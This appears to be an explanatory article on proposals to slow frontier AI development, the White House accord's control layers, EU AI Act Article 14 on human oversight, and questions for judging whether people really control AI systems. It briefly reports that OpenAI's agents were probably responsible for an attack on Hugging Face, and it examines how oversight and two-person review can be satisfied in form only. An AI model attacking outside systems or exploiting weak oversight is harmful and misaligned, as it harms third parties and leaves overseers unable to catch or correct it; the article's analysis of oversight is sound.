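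On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, but he did not propose that they stop. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) also warned that commercial incentives encourage a race to the bottom. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The laboratories stated their intent but did not agree on a speed or a penalty for exceeding it.

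On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, although Trump called it "morally binding". The companies promise four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems;
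- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method. An auditor can report that a model is dangerous, but the company decides whether to stop it. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes the approach as corporate self-policing. The firm also explains an executive order issued the same day that directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. In US government documents, "super intelligence" may therefore refer to ordinary AI, such as a chatbot.

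The accord gained deadlines on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to hold a board review by then. These are the first commitments under the accord that outsiders can easily check, though missing them would still not break any law.

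Amodei had meanwhile asked for a law. He published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November, and wrote on X, in a post that Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reproduces, that he wanted the law to limit how fast AI improves itself, so that people keep a part in developing it. The fullest summary is in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He proposes that:

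- companies assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, not only at release;
- government agencies or licensed third parties test the models, and regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use;
- outside evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, as bank supervisors do;
- companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to advance the next one, except for safety work;
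- models above certain capability thresholds need matching improvements in safety.

Under this law, North would gain nothing by skipping a 10-day examination, because it would have to wait at least 60 days anyway. The law would not bind a company in another country. Amodei also gives no values for the thresholds, which an agency would still have to choose.

Anthropic has taken smaller steps on its own. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds this absurdly little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he makes what he calls an optimistic assumption, that AI will still be six generations from a dangerous level when self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would then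 delay that level by 12 weeks. The waits that Amodei wants required by law would delay it by 12 to 18 months.

Outsiders cannot verify the six-week delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The same critic believes the delay is real, because Anthropic had mentioned it in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. The cost of the delay is hard to judge. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, but index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons.

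Mowshowitz's more basic objection, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is that by racing to the frontier to set a good example there, Anthropic also induces others to race.

OpenAI answered within hours. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese-language report, says that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a flexible cap on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may be. A company would have to prove its safeguards at one level before moving to the next, starting with whether people can see and understand what the model is doing. OpenAI suggests measuring the level by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare. OpenAI did not say what role governments would have or what would happen to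 a company that broke the cap. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, sees no need for the industry to slow down, though a slowdown would reduce his company's chip sales.

### A legal duty of human oversight

The European Union has already written human oversight into law. Article 14 of its AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants or assess who can have a loan. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

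- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

According to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for police and border control.

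None of this applies yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027.

A company could meet such a duty in form only. For example, a bank might require an employee to review 480 loan decisions in an eight-hour day, one a minute. She has taken the course on automation bias, the screen explains each decision, and she has an override key and a stop button. But every override requires a written justification that takes 15 minutes, and the stop button halts all lending. She approves everything. The bank can show an inspector all five items on the list. The inspector could still object that she is not overseeing the system effectively, but would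 need the bank's records of time spent and decisions overturned to prove it.

The two-person rule has the same weakness. If each reviewer catches half of the false matches and they work independently, a quarter get through. If the second reviewer signs because the first one did, half get through.

Even read strictly, Article 14 would do little about a singularity. AI research is not among the uses listed in Annex III, so the article does not require a person to approve a model before a laboratory uses it to build the next one.

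### Four questions about real control

When a company or government says that people remain in control, a reader can ask who can stop the system. The answer should be a particular person or office whose order takes effect without anyone else's consent. Under the White House accord, somebody at the company still holds that power. Amodei's proposed law would also give it to a regulator.

The time people take to stop an AI system should be counted from when the harm begins, so it includes the time needed to discover the harm and trace its source. The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. Even a switch that worked within a second would not have helped during that week, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were probably involved.

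The content and source of the information overseers would act on also matter. An overseer who depends on the system's own reports will miss whatever the system leaves out, and has a limited ability to check the rest. An outside evaluator with an employee's access is in a better position than one who reads the company's summary. The public is in the worst position because it cannot even confirm when a training run was due to start.

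The last thing to find out is what the person who orders a stop would lose. The bank employee would spend 15 minutes on each override and might lose her job if she halted lending for a day. A chief executive might lose a lead over competitors, and a government might lose tax revenue or fear falling behind a rival state. The best evidence of control is a past case in which someone with the same powers stopped a system against their own interest, the system stayed off until the problem was fixed, and that person kept their position.
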